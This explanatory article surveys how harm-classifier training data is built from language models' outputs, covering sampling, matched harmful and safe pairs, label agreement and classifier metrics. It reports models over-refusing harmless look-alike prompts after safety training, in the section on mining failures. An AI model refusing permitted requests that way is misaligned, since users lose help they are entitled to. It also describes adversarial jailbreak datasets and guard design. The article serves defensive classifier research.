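# Building harm-classifier training data from a model's own outputs, and the limits of embedding-based filtering

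## What is a harm classifier, and why train it on a model's own outputs?

A harm classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or safe. The text may be a user's prompt to a chat assistant, or the prompt together with the assistant's response. Developers also call it a guard model because they run it beside a large language model to block harmful text that the larger model's own safety training misses. A written policy defines "harmful", usually by listing categories such as weapons, fraud or self-harm and describing what counts as harmful in each. The classifier is often a small language model retrained for this task. It learns to distinguish harmful text from safe text using labelled examples, and language models wrote many of the responses in those examples.

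A guard can check the prompt or the response. An input guard, such as the one Astroware AI, a company, describes in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), labels the prompt before the assistant generates anything. An output guard labels the response. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) argue for having both because an innocent question about pesticide toxicity can lead to an answer that begins describing a synthesis route several paragraphs in, with no sign of this in the prompt. Their output guard computes a probability of harm at every token (roughly, every word fragment) of the response, so an application can stop the response partway through. Many older guards label only the finished text. Both kinds of output guard usually read the prompt too, because whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on what the user asked for.

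### Harm and refusal

A refusal classifier, unlike a harm classifier, labels whether the model declined the request or carried it out. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the question "How to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. A correct answer is harmless. If the model mistakes this for a question about violence and refuses, its response is useless but also harmless. A harm classifier gives both responses the same label, so a developer can't use it to measure how often the model refuses reasonable requests.

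Rao and colleagues tested how badly harm classifiers perform as refusal detectors. They took the classifiers available at the time, counted every "safe" label as a refusal and every "harmful" label as a compliance, and scored the results out of 100 on F1, a measure defined below. Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta, scored 90.8 at detecting harmful responses and 64.1 at detecting refusals. On refusals, a list of refusal phrases scored 71.0, and GPT-4, prompted for the task, scored 98.1. With only the harmful prompts included, Llama Guard 2's refusal score rose to 85.0, as expected, because a safe response to a harmful prompt is usually a refusal.

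A refusal phrase also doesn't guarantee that a response is safe. Lenin and colleagues sort responses into complied, refused and mixed, but assign the safety label from the content alone, so a response that opens with "I can't help with that" and then gives the procedure is unsafe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a shared-task entry, tried marking a model's output unsafe whenever the query was harmful and the output contained no refusal phrase. This rule reached an F1 of only 0.64, which the paper attributes to the rule ignoring the body of the text, where the harm lay.

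A prompt's label also doesn't determine its response's label. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and had another language model label the 41,944 responses. The prompts' original sources had labelled 53% of them malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were labelled harmful. Prompt and response labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs, barely better than chance. Some of that gap comes from definitions, because two of the four sources use "malicious" to mean an attempt to override the model's instructions, which need not involve a request for anything dangerous. Still, most of the disagreement came from prompts labelled malicious that got safe responses, and a guard that judges only the prompt would have blocked those responses.

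### Why generate the responses?

The simplest reason to train on a model's own outputs is that harmful exchanges are rare in ordinary use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that Anthropic's classifier for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flags 0.05% of production traffic. This is only a rough guide to how much harmful content there is, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. If the true rate were 0.05%, a team would have to search 20 million exchanges to find 10,000 harmful ones. Mishra and colleagues got harmful responses 3.66% of the time from a roughly even mixture of malicious and ordinary prompts. Even at that rate, collecting 10,000 harmful responses would take about 273,000 attempts. A team that chooses the prompts, the model and the sampling instructions can get harmful responses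 at a much higher rate.

People could write the examples instead, but that is expensive. Labeling alone took more than 70 crowdworkers for the BeaverTails dataset, described below. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, synthetic text cuts the cost of annotation, but it also tends to be cleaner and more uniform than real traffic, so it makes a classifier look more accurate than it is.

Training on a model's own outputs also helps match the style of the text the classifier will see in use. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Llama Guard* that language models' writing differs from human writing in style and length, and that it covers a wider range of harms than the hate speech on which older moderation tools concentrate. A classifier's accuracy may hold only while new inputs resemble the data used to tune it, an assumption that *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed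 Safety Classifiers* (2026) sets out to monitor. Prompts and conversation lengths also shift, and training on the model's own outputs doesn't address those changes unless the prompts are realistic.

The practice took shape in 2023. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected several answers per question from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and had crowdworkers label each question and answer as a unit across 14 categories of harm. The larger release has 333,963 labelled entries. That December, Inan and colleagues at Meta released the first Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They retrained the model on three quarters of a dataset of just 13,997 prompts and responses, and kept the rest for evaluation. They say they were the first to treat prompt classification and response classification as separate tasks for one model, and an in-house team labelled both the prompt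 and the response in each pair. On held-out responses, Llama Guard scored 0.953 for area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect), against 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service. Those responses came from the same dataset as Llama Guard's training data and were labelled under the same policy, which gave it a considerable advantage over OpenAI's service.

### Three degrees of "own"

In the strictest sense, own-output data comes from the model that the classifier will monitor. BeaverTails comes close to this. Ji and colleagues trained a harm-scoring model on Alpaca-7B's answers, then used its scores to retrain Alpaca-7B. But a well-behaved model produces very little harmful output to train on. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports an attempt, across 15 models, to build a set of harmful requests that included some the model had answered.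 The models answered almost none of the standard requests, and for 14 of the 15, at least 95% of the set still consisted of requests the model had refused. Because harmful requests and refusals almost always occur together in such data, a classifier cannot learn to distinguish them.

More loosely, a model's "own outputs" can include those of models related to the one the classifier monitors. Inan and colleagues drew their responses from an internal Llama checkpoint. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, found that their safety-trained models rarely wrote anything unsafe, so they used a base model from the same family that had not yet gone through safety training.

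The loosest option is to use a pool of other models, as many well-known datasets do. WildGuard's training responses came from a suite of models, and *GLiGuard* (2026) and *Predict, Don't React* (2026) still train new guards on its data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which safety-trained models write the harmless responses and models without safety training write the harmful ones. Lenin and colleagues argue that using several generators keeps the guard from relying on any one model's writing style.

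Mishra and colleagues offer some evidence that failures are often specific to a model or model family. Of the 509 prompts that made at least one of the seven models respond harmfully, 159 did so for exactly one model and only 18 for all seven. Another 43 caused failures in all three models from Google's Gemma family and in no others. A dataset of other models' responses will therefore leave out many prompts on which the monitored model fails, though responses from a related model are a better substitute than those from an unrelated one. These counts don't show whether a classifier judges a model's text better after training on that model's text.

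### The process in outline

An invented example will serve for the whole procedure. The prompt is "How do I get limescale off my toilet bowl?"

1. **Prompts.** The team collects or generates requests that cover the policy, including innocent ones like this.
2. **Responses.** It samples the model many times. Each sampled response is a rollout. One rollout recommends an acidic descaler, an hour's wait, a scrub and a rinse, with the window open. Another gives the same advice in nearly the same words but adds a splash of bleach on top of the descaler "for extra power", a mixture that releases chlorine gas. The two make a contrastive pair, alike in most respects but with opposite labels. The safe one is a hard negative, a safe example that closely resembles a harmful one.
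3. **Labels.** People, or a language model acting as judge, apply the policy. The prompt label is "safe" in both cases. The response labels differ.
4. **Duplicate removal.** Fifty rollouts of one prompt will include many that differ by a word or two, and the team drops the repeats. It has to do so without dropping half of the pair, which also differs by only a few words.
5. **Similarity filtering.** The team compares new responses with a seed set of known harmful ones and keeps those that lie close. Some teams may prefer to filter before labelling, so as to spend the labelling effort on likelier candidates.
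6. **Training.** The classifier adjusts its parameters until its output matches the labels.
7. **Testing.** The team measures errors on responses to prompts that the classifier has never met.

### Vectors and similarity

Similarity filtering requires turning texts into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A text embedding is a vector that a separate encoder model computes to represent a text's meaning. An activation vector comes from inside the language model itself, which computes one for every token at each of its layers. A classifier can work on activations directly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, a linear probe. The probe multiplies each token's activation vector from a middle layer by learned weights, averages the results over the text, and flags the text if the average passes a threshold. This takes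 little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations.

For probes, it is less clear what counts as a model's "own" data, because the activations have to come from the monitored model but the text can come from other sources. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for one named model and fed that model some transcripts that other models had written.

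The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of components, but this example uses three. Suppose a harmful answer about limescale has the embedding (2, 1, 2) and its safe counterpart has (2, 2, 1). Each vector has length 3, and their dot product is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so their similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. A fraudulent email, which is harmful in a different way, has the embedding (1, 2, −2), also of length 3. Its dot product with the harmful limescale answer is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so their similarity is 0. A filter with the harmful limescale answer as its only seed and a cutoff of 0.8 would keep the safe answer and miss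 the fraudulent email.

### Precision, recall and F1

Recall is the share of harmful responses that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. If 40 of 1,000 responses are harmful and the classifier flags 50, 30 of them correctly, its recall is 30/40, or 0.75, and its precision is 30/50, or 0.60. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, here 0.67, and it is low whenever either one is low. Accuracy would be misleading because a classifier that never flagged anything would get 96% of the labels right, close to this one's 97%.

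Precision also depends on how common harm is in the test data. The invented classifier wrongly flags 20 of 960 safe responses, about 2%. If half of the test responses were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.97 instead of 0.60. Datasets for training guards are often near that balance; 55% of the larger BeaverTails release is unsafe. Precision measured on such a dataset is weak evidence of how the guard will perform on ordinary traffic.

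Mishra and colleagues tested on data with few harmful responses, which makes their figures more sobering and more useful. Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard, had a precision of 0.17 and a recall of 0.45 as released, for an F1 of 0.25. After they retrained it on their own pairs, precision rose to 0.75, recall to 0.88 and F1 to 0.81. At those rates, in a test set of 6,998 pairs with about 249 harmful ones, the retrained guard caught roughly 218 harmful responses, missed 31 and flagged 73 safe ones. The retraining taught the guard a new definition of harm and also exposed it to the writing of the same seven models that produced the test responses, so the gain can't all be attributed to familiarity with their writing.

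## How are matched harmful and safe responses generated?

In the limescale example, the model happened to give one dangerous answer and one safe answer to the same question. Some datasets rely on pairs that arise by chance like this. For others, the team instructs a model to write both responses and must decide what they should have in common, which can be a prompt, an author, a topic or even their entire text. A classifier can't use anything the responses share to tell them apart, so each thing the team holds constant removes one way of getting the right label for the wrong reason.

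### Sampling one model repeatedly

For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues took questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers and sampled several answers to each from Alpaca-7B. In the smaller of the two releases, 7,774 questions produced 30,207 labelled answers. About three quarters of the questions got three answers, a fifth got six and the rest got more. Crowdworkers judged 57% of the answers unsafe. The larger release repeats each of its 99,734 different question-and-answer pairs because several crowdworkers labelled each one.

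Ji and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1.5 to get varied answers. A language model gives each candidate next token a score $z_i$, and at temperature $T$ it picks that token with probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. If one token is nine times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is only about 4.3 times as likely at 1.5, so unusual continuations turn up more often. They also restricted each choice to the 30 most likely tokens, which limits how strange the text can get. The higher temperature sacrifices some realism, since a model running at a lower temperature would write many of these answers less often.

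Whether a prompt yields a pair depends on how often the model fails on it. If each rollout is harmful with probability $p$, the chance that $K$ rollouts include at least one harmful and one safe response is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

With three rollouts and BeaverTails' average of 57%, that comes to 73%. The true share of three-answer questions with both kinds of answer is probably lower, because some questions draw an unsafe answer nearly every time and others almost never do. Still, Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers so readily that three rollouts were often enough to produce a pair. Pairs are much harder to get from a better-behaved model. If it fails on a prompt 1% of the time, three rollouts produce a pair in 3% of cases, and even 64 rollouts produce one only 47% of the time.

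### Asking for a refusal and a compliance

Telling the model what to write is much quicker. For the WildGuardMix dataset, Rao and colleagues sent each prompt to a pool of eight models, among them GPT-3.5 and small Llama and Mistral models, with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then checked whether each response did what the instruction asked, and the team relabelled those that hadn't. They kept a matched refusal and compliance for each of 17,821 prompts, which gives 35,642 prompt-response items:

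- 6,062 direct harmful prompts
- 2,931 direct benign prompts
- 4,489 adversarial harmful prompts, which disguise what they ask for
- 4,339 adversarial benign prompts, which look like disguised requests but aren't

Only harmful prompts can be expected to produce both a harmful response and a safe one. For a benign prompt, such as the limescale question, the refusal and the compliance are usually both harmless, so the pair is mainly useful for training a refusal classifier. If every compliance with a harmful prompt is harmful and all other responses are harmless, then 10,551 of the 35,642 responses (about 30%) are harmful.

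Even on harmful prompts, the contrast is coarse, because a refusal and a full compliance usually differ in opening words, length and tone as well as in harm. The limescale pair is much harder to separate because both answers comply and one adds a splash of bleach. Instructing a model to refuse or comply will rarely produce a pair like that.

Rao and colleagues partly fixed this. They trained a classifier on an early version of the data and studied its mistakes, most of which were on compliances that contained caveats or warnings. They then had GPT-4 write more responses of those kinds. In one kind, the assistant takes a harmless figure of speech literally and warns the user against it, but still answers the question. In another, it carries out most of a list of tasks and declines one. This added 1,167 refusals and 1,167 compliances, about 6% of the prompt-response pairs in the training set.

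Their ablations (retraining the classifier with one part of the data removed) suggest that this method works better for refusal detection than for harm detection. Removing the direct synthetic prompts and their responses lowered F1 for refusals on the team's own test set from 88.6 to 84.9, while F1 for harmful responses went from 75.4 to 75.5. Removing the adversarial prompts and their responses instead lowered F1 by 1.0 point for refusals and 1.5 points for harmful responses. Each run kept the other half of the synthetic data, so these figures probably understate what the matched responses contribute together.

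### Writing from a policy

A team can also generate examples for each category in its written policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for the predecessor of the system that Cunningham and colleagues later reported on. The policy, called a "constitution", consists of two lists of plain-language categories, one harmful and one harmless. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining the properties of household chemicals. A model wrote queries covering the categories, then wrote both harmful and harmless outputs for each query. Another model removed accidental refusals, so the harmless output answers the query and is a closer match for the harmful one than a refusal would be.

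Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of the harmless list by retraining their classifiers without the data generated from it, while keeping a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the generated harmless data improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful ones because they lower the scores it gives to innocent text, so the team can set a lower blocking threshold and still keep false alarms below a limit. Suppose that innocent chemistry questions score as high as 0.8. The threshold then has to be above 0.8, and an attack that scores 0.7 gets through. If training on harmless chemistry brings those innocent scores down to 0.3, the team can lower the threshold and catch the attack.

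They also sorted the harmless categories into three groups (harmless chemistry, harmless material on other subjects, and harmful material on other subjects) and removed each in turn. The last group counts as harmless because the classifiers are meant to flag only chemical weapons content, so they should allow plans for a bank robbery. Removing any group made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both. A safe set made up only of close look-alikes of harmful material would therefore have produced worse classifiers.

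Benign look-alikes can also be too close to harmful examples, and they are useful as hard negatives only if they really are benign. Sharma and colleagues had an automated system that generated both attacks and supposedly benign examples. They left its data out of the chemical-weapons classifiers because the benign examples resembled the harmful categories so closely that they made the training data noisier.

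*HaloGuard 1.0* takes the same approach further, though only for prompts. Its constitution has 2,940 narrow subcategories. For a harmful one such as arson, it lists the words that harmful and legitimate requests share, and the legitimate uses most likely to cause a false alarm, such as fire investigation. A model then writes a harmful prompt and its benign twin in a single call, changing only the intent and keeping the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible. Both prompts copy the length and tone of a real one, which is meant to make them less clean than synthetic text usually is.

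The released corpus has 1,259,451 records, in three groups:

| Group | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless-boundary (safe, but close to a particular harmful category) | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Shared-harmless (broadly benign requests) | 216,137 | 17.2% |

Nearly three quarters of the safe records are therefore close to a harmful category. The boundary records should prevent false alarms on questions like a fire investigator's, while the shared safe group should prevent them on everyday requests that contain aggressive wording or odd formatting. The same method could produce matched responses, though *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't test this. The prompt would stay fixed, and a model would be asked for a dangerous answer and a safe one that use the same vocabulary and differ only in their advice.

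A narrower version targets one known weakness. Nagireddy, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *When in Doubt, Cascade*, found that early versions of their social bias detector mainly failed to distinguish using harmful language from mentioning it, as when a history lesson quotes a slur. They built a pipeline around that distinction, with instructions drawn from a taxonomy, to generate over 300,000 contrastive samples. Like Rao and colleagues' extra responses, these samples target errors a classifier has already made, so the method requires a first classifier and someone to study its errors.

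### Many authors, or one text

The SingGuard Team at Ant Group (2026) used 74 open models in *SingGuard-NSFA* so that no one generator's style would dominate the data. Their classifier protects agents (AI systems that run commands and use tools) from threats such as planted instructions and credential theft. It leaves out the violence and sexual content that most guards cover.

The team defined 160 kinds of risky query and 25 kinds of risky response. Generation then ran in two rounds:

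1. Each of the 74 models received each definition and wrote pairs, each made up of a risky example and a safe one that resembled it on the surface. For responses, that took 74 × 25 = 1,850 generation prompts.
2. The team took at most one risky example per model and risk, and gave it to the whole set of models as a seed for further pairs. They then kept about 1,000 examples per kind of risk, balanced so that no generator dominated.

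Between and after these rounds, other models checked the labels, and the team removed near-duplicates and translated the text into 132 more languages. The final response set has 274,034 examples, of which about 43% are risky. Seeding affected the number of examples. When the team processed the rounds separately, the first produced 53,786 response examples and the second produced 220,700.

The same model writes both responses in a pair, so a classifier can't separate them by recognising which model wrote them. The filters weaken this safeguard because they process harmful and safe examples separately and may remove only one response from a pair.

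The published results also give some idea of how much generated test data inflates a classifier's scores. All four SingGuard models reached an F1 of at least 94% on test sets from essentially the same pipeline, though with different prompt templates and descriptions. The largest model scored 91.29% on queries adapted from five public datasets. Some of that gap may come from differences in what counts as a risk in the five datasets.

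*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) holds even more constant by using identical text in both halves of a pair. Its classifier reads the text together with a yes-or-no question, which differs between the halves. For example, the limescale answer with the bleach is labeled yes when paired with "Does this response give dangerous household advice?" and no when paired with "Does this response help someone commit fraud?" The classifier can't infer the label from the text's author or length, because these are the same in both examples.

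A language model generates these pairs from a safe text, a target category and a closely related sibling category. In one call, it rewrites the text to fit the target but not the sibling, and writes a question about each category. The categories form a tree, so the rewritten text is also a "yes" example for every broader category above the target, without further generation. This method produced about 4.4 million of the 54.1 million training samples. Most of the others came from public text datasets.

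The generated data raised F1 from 61.1% to 84.4% on a validation set whose categories differ from those used in training. Recall rose from 46.0% to 95.0%, while precision fell from 90.8% to 75.9%, so the classifier flagged much more content as harmful, including more safe content. On Aegis 2.0, an established benchmark, F1 fell from 88.5% to 87.1%. Merging the weights of several versions of the model recovered most of that loss, and the merged model scored 91.3% on a separate test set written by different language models. The 91.3% result deserves more weight than the rise to 84.4%, because the language models that wrote the training data also wrote the validation set.

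Unlike the other recipes, this one teaches the classifier which rule the rewritten content breaks, as the content is harmful under both questions. Such pairs are good for training a guard to follow a new policy, but they don't show it how a harmful response differs from a safe one that looks similar. Shieldstral gets that contrast from its other data.

### Who writes the harmful half?

All of these recipes except repeated sampling require a model that will write harmful text on request, and safety-trained models often refuse. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 for most of their extra responses, but it detected and refused the harmful requests, so they used their pool of other models to generate the compliant responses. The SingGuard Team found that some generators produced no valid risky examples for some kinds of risk. Builders therefore use less restricted models. The Qwen Team used a base model,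 and Sharma and colleagues used a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm.

If a restricted model then writes the safe half, the two classes come from different models. *The Safety Reminder* (2025) used this approach to build a dataset for making image-reading models safer. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has weak safety training, wrote the harmful responses, and GPT-4o mini wrote the safe ones. Llama Guard 3 then removed any LLaVA response that wasn't harmful. That filter makes the labels more reliable, but it also means every harmful response comes from LLaVA and every safe one from GPT-4o mini. A classifier could label this data perfectly by learning to recognise the two models' styles, without learning anything about harm.

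A partial split is nearly as bad. Suppose that a less restricted model writes 90% of the harmful responses and 10% of the safe ones, and that the classes are the same size. A classifier could then label 90% of the responses correctly just by recognising which model wrote them. Such a split can arise unintentionally if every model receives both instructions but the cautious ones keep refusing to comply. The cautious models then supply mostly refusals, and the compliant ones supply most of the harmful responses. A later section discusses how much this damages a finished classifier.

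The obvious remedy is to have the less restricted model write the safe responses too, as Sharma and colleagues did. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a similar method for a reward model, which scores responses during another model's training. The same five open models generated both safe and unsafe responses to harmful prompts, and the builders filtered the results. Filtering can still leave the five models unevenly represented in the two classes, so a team has to count each model's responses in each class after filtering as well as before.

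*CG-Probes* (2026) guards against a related problem, that a classifier may do well in testing because it recognises a generator's style. The paper studies questions from patients, and real logs contained only 30 safety queries of "grade 2". *CG-Probes* kept all 30 for evaluation and used a model to create training examples by rewriting real queries. This model came from a different family than the one that selected the evaluation queries, so a style specific to either family was unlikely to explain good results.

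If a single less restricted model writes both the harmful and the safe responses, neither will be in the style of the model that the classifier will monitor. Drawing the pairs from two checkpoints of one model is a compromise. The other option is to return to repeated sampling, with enough rollouts to find the failures of a well-behaved model.

### Mining a model's own failures

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) did this in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They wanted to make the model itself safer and did not train a classifier, but the first half of their procedure is what someone building a classifier would need.

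Llama 3 8B generated 64 responses to each of 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Three guard models labeled each response harmful or safe by majority vote. A prompt's harmful rate is the share of its responses labeled harmful, and it serves as a measure of how hard the prompt is for this model. All 64 responses were safe for 2,607 prompts and harmful for 5. The other 2,388 prompts had at least one harmful response and one safe one. Results for a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, were similar, with 2,488 such prompts.

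Many of these prompts barely qualified. In the easier half of the 8B model's 2,388 prompts, 39% had exactly one harmful rollout in 64. Sampling only three or six rollouts, as for BeaverTails, would have missed nearly all of those. Each prompt in the harder half had about six or more harmful rollouts, so that half alone should contain at least 7,000. The same model wrote both the harmful and the safe rollouts for each prompt.

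For each prompt in the harder half, Gupta and colleagues picked one safe rollout at random and trained the model to produce it. They did not use the harmful rollouts. They then repeated the training with an equal number of harmless prompts mixed in. These were long, role-play-style prompts that resembled attacks, each paired with a rollout in which the model had answered.

| | 8B: before | 8B: hard prompts only | 8B: with look-alikes | 3B: before | 3B: hard prompts only | 3B: with look-alikes |
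|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (WildJailbreak) | 11.5% | 2.1% | 5.1% | 20.1% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| Refusals of harmless look-alikes (WildJailbreak) | 22.4% | 83.8% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 90.0% | 66.2% |
| Refusals of plain harmless prompts (WildGuardMix) | 4.5% | 32.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 55.1% | 19.0% |

Training on the hard prompts alone nearly eliminated successful attacks, but largely by teaching the models to refuse anything that looked like an attack. The 8B model went from refusing about one look-alike in five to refusing more than four in five. Training itself doesn't explain this increase, because training on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised the refusal rate only to 32.4%. Adding look-alikes to the training data reversed much of the increase but let a few more attacks succeed. Even then, the 8B model refused more than twice as many look-alikes as it had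 before training, and the 3B model more than four times as many.

Choosing the hardest prompts also made the 8B model refuse more look-alikes. When Gupta and colleagues mixed look-alikes with a random half of the 2,388 prompts instead, the model refused 30.0% of look-alikes rather than 49.0%, but let through 7.9% of attacks rather than 5.1%.

These figures describe a model that answers users, and the same data may affect a classifier differently. But HaloGuard's boundary records aim to prevent the same failure. If every training example that looks a certain way has the same label, a classifier can predict the label from the look alone. Anyone who mines harmful rollouts from attack-shaped prompts will therefore probably need safe responses to attack-shaped prompts too. Some can come from safe rollouts on the same prompts, though many of those will be refusals. The rest can come from compliant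 answers to harmless prompts that look like attacks.

### Choosing a recipe

These datasets serve different policies, and their builders tested on different benchmarks, so readers can't use the published scores to rank the methods. The datasets' designs still make the trade-offs fairly clear.

Repeated sampling produces the most realistic responses, provided that the sampled model is the one the classifier will monitor, because the harmful responses are that model's actual failures. A model asked to write a harmful response may produce something more blatant than a real failure. Anchoring the text in real prompts, as *HaloGuard 1.0* does, makes the style of the requests more realistic but does not improve the responses.

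Sampling, however, gives the least control over how the two responses differ. Two rollouts of one prompt may differ by a single dangerous sentence or in every line. Asking for a refusal and a compliant response keeps the prompt the same, but almost everything else can vary. Asking for a risky example and a safe look-alike produces much more closely matched pairs, if the generator follows the instructions. Shieldstral's pairs are the most closely matched, at least for learning to tell one rule from another.

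Response diversity is highest in *SingGuard-NSFA*, which uses 74 generators, and lowest when 64 rollouts come from a single model, since many of those will be nearly the same. Mishra and colleagues found that many failures are specific to one model, so more variety isn't always better for a team monitoring a single model.

More realistic pairs take far more generation and labelling. Gupta and colleagues generated 320,000 rollouts per model and had three judges label each one, or 134 rollouts for every prompt that yielded a pair on the 8B model. HaloGuard's generator writes a pair of prompts in one call, and one Shieldstral call produces at least two training examples. Much of the work in policy-driven recipes comes at the start, in writing and checking thousands of categories. *HaloGuard 1.0* requires each benign category to name real statutes, cases or agencies, and about 3% of those references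 had to be corrected. If the policy later changes, a team can edit the text and generate the data again, whereas a team that relies on crowdworkers has to pay them to relabel it.

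## Who labels the responses, and how often are the labels wrong?

The label for each response can come from the instruction given to the generator, the label already on the prompt, human annotators, or a language model acting as judge. The first two require no extra labeling work, but they are the least reliable because neither is based on reading the response.

### Labels that exist before the response does

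A team can label a response by the instruction given to the model, recording it as harmful if the model was told to comply with a harmful request and as safe if it was told to refuse. Models don't always follow these instructions, which is why Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 re-sort the WildGuardMix responses that didn't match their intended label. The label can also be wrong when the model does follow the instruction. The guidelines for WildGuard's annotators describe a user who asks how to make a bomb and gets instructions for a bath bomb. This counts as compliance because the model doesn't try to refuse, but the answer is harmless. The guidelines also count a response as a refusal if it declines one part of a request and carries out the rest, even though the rest may be harmful.

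Copying the prompt's label to the response is much less accurate, at least when the generator rarely produces harmful responses. If Mishra and colleagues had done this in their October 2026 study, at least 93% of the roughly 22,000 "harmful" labels would have been wrong.

Lenin and colleagues used some generators with reduced safety training, so their corpus is a more favorable test of labels copied from prompts. It has 264,059 responses to prompts from the harmful part of their constitution but only 144,721 unsafe responses in total, so copied labels would have been wrong for at least 45% of the responses to harmful prompts.

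### How far people agree

The crowdworkers who labelled the larger BeaverTails release in 2023 agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time, according to Ji and colleagues. Some of that agreement is luck. Two people who guessed at random, each choosing "unsafe" 55% of the time as the crowdworkers did, would agree on about 51% of answers. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

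$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For BeaverTails, kappa is about 0.63 if the 81.68% refers to pairs of crowdworkers. Fleiss' kappa extends this to three or more raters by averaging agreement over all pairs.

In 2024, Rao and colleagues had three annotators answer three questions about each exchange in WildGuard's test set. They also compared GPT-4's labels on 500 training items with the majority vote of human annotators.

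| Question | Fleiss' kappa between annotators | GPT-4's agreement with the human vote |
|---|---|---|
| Is the prompt harmful? | 0.55 | 92% |
| Is the response a refusal? | 0.72 | 95% |
| Is the response harmful? | 0.50 | 82% |

Response harm comes last in both columns, but its kappa is lower than the kappa for prompts mainly because few responses were harmful. Only 299 of the 1,766 test responses (17%) were harmful, so annotators would agree about 72% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.50 corresponds to an observed agreement of roughly 86%. Prompts were close to evenly split between harmful and harmless, so a kappa of 0.55 corresponds to only about 78%. Both conversions ignore the "unsure" option that annotators had. The annotators probably agreed on responses more often than on prompts.

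That can't explain the GPT-4 column, which has no correction for chance and where response harm is still ten points below prompt harm. If 82% agreement is typical of the training set, a panel of annotators would have reversed the harm label on around 6,400 of its 35,642 matched responses. This may be one reason the finished WildGuard classifier was much better at detecting refusals than harmful responses.

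Judging harm is also harder than recognising a refusal, which is usually clear from what the response does. To decide whether an answer is harmful, the annotator has to judge how much usable detail it gives, whether the detail is correct, and where the policy draws the line. *AURA* (2025) reports a similar gap, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83 for harmful queries and 0.62 for responses, although its annotators had to choose among four combinations of safety and helpfulness for each response, which makes agreement harder. Ji and colleagues also compared the verdicts of people, GPT-4 and their own classifier on four models' answers. The three disagreed more about the two Alpaca models, which gave many unsafe answers, than about Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, which gave fewer. So disagreement is most common in data with many unsafe answers, which is the kind most needed to train a harm classifier.

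Agreement rates also roughly indicate how often a single label is wrong. Suppose that every case has a right answer, and that each BeaverTails crowdworker errs independently and equally often on safe and unsafe answers. An agreement rate of 81.68% then implies that about 10% of individual labels are wrong, and a majority vote of three would reduce this to about 3%. The smaller BeaverTails release has only one crowdworker's label per answer, so its users can't use a majority vote.

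Majority voting doesn't help when the policy is ambiguous about a case. For example, an answer to the limescale question might recommend an acidic descaler without warning against adding bleach. A policy that forbids "dangerous household advice" doesn't specify whether leaving out a warning counts. Three careful annotators may split two to one, and the majority label then records only which reading more of them chose.

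Ji and colleagues first asked crowdworkers to judge safety and rank the answers in one step, and rejected every batch in the first two weeks. The disputes were over what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question, whether an incorrect answer is harmful, and how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. The researchers then split the safety judgement into 14 narrower ones, one for each category of harm, and counted an answer as safe only if it passed all 14. This raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. Over two months, agreement between the crowdworkers and the research team rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. That figure measures how well the crowdworkers learned the researchers' policy, and may differ from how often they agreed with one another.

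### How far judges agree with people

A judge model can label an entire corpus, and researchers usually check its labels against human labels on a sample. Mishra and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, whether each response complied with a malicious intent. Two people labelled 1,050 of the same responses.

| Pair of raters | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 and Annotator 2 | 92.57% | 0.66 |
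| Annotator 1 and the judge | 95.43% | 0.83 |
| Annotator 2 and the judge | 92.57% | 0.67 |

The judge agreed with Annotator 1 more than the two human annotators agreed with each other, so by this standard it was as good as a third annotator.

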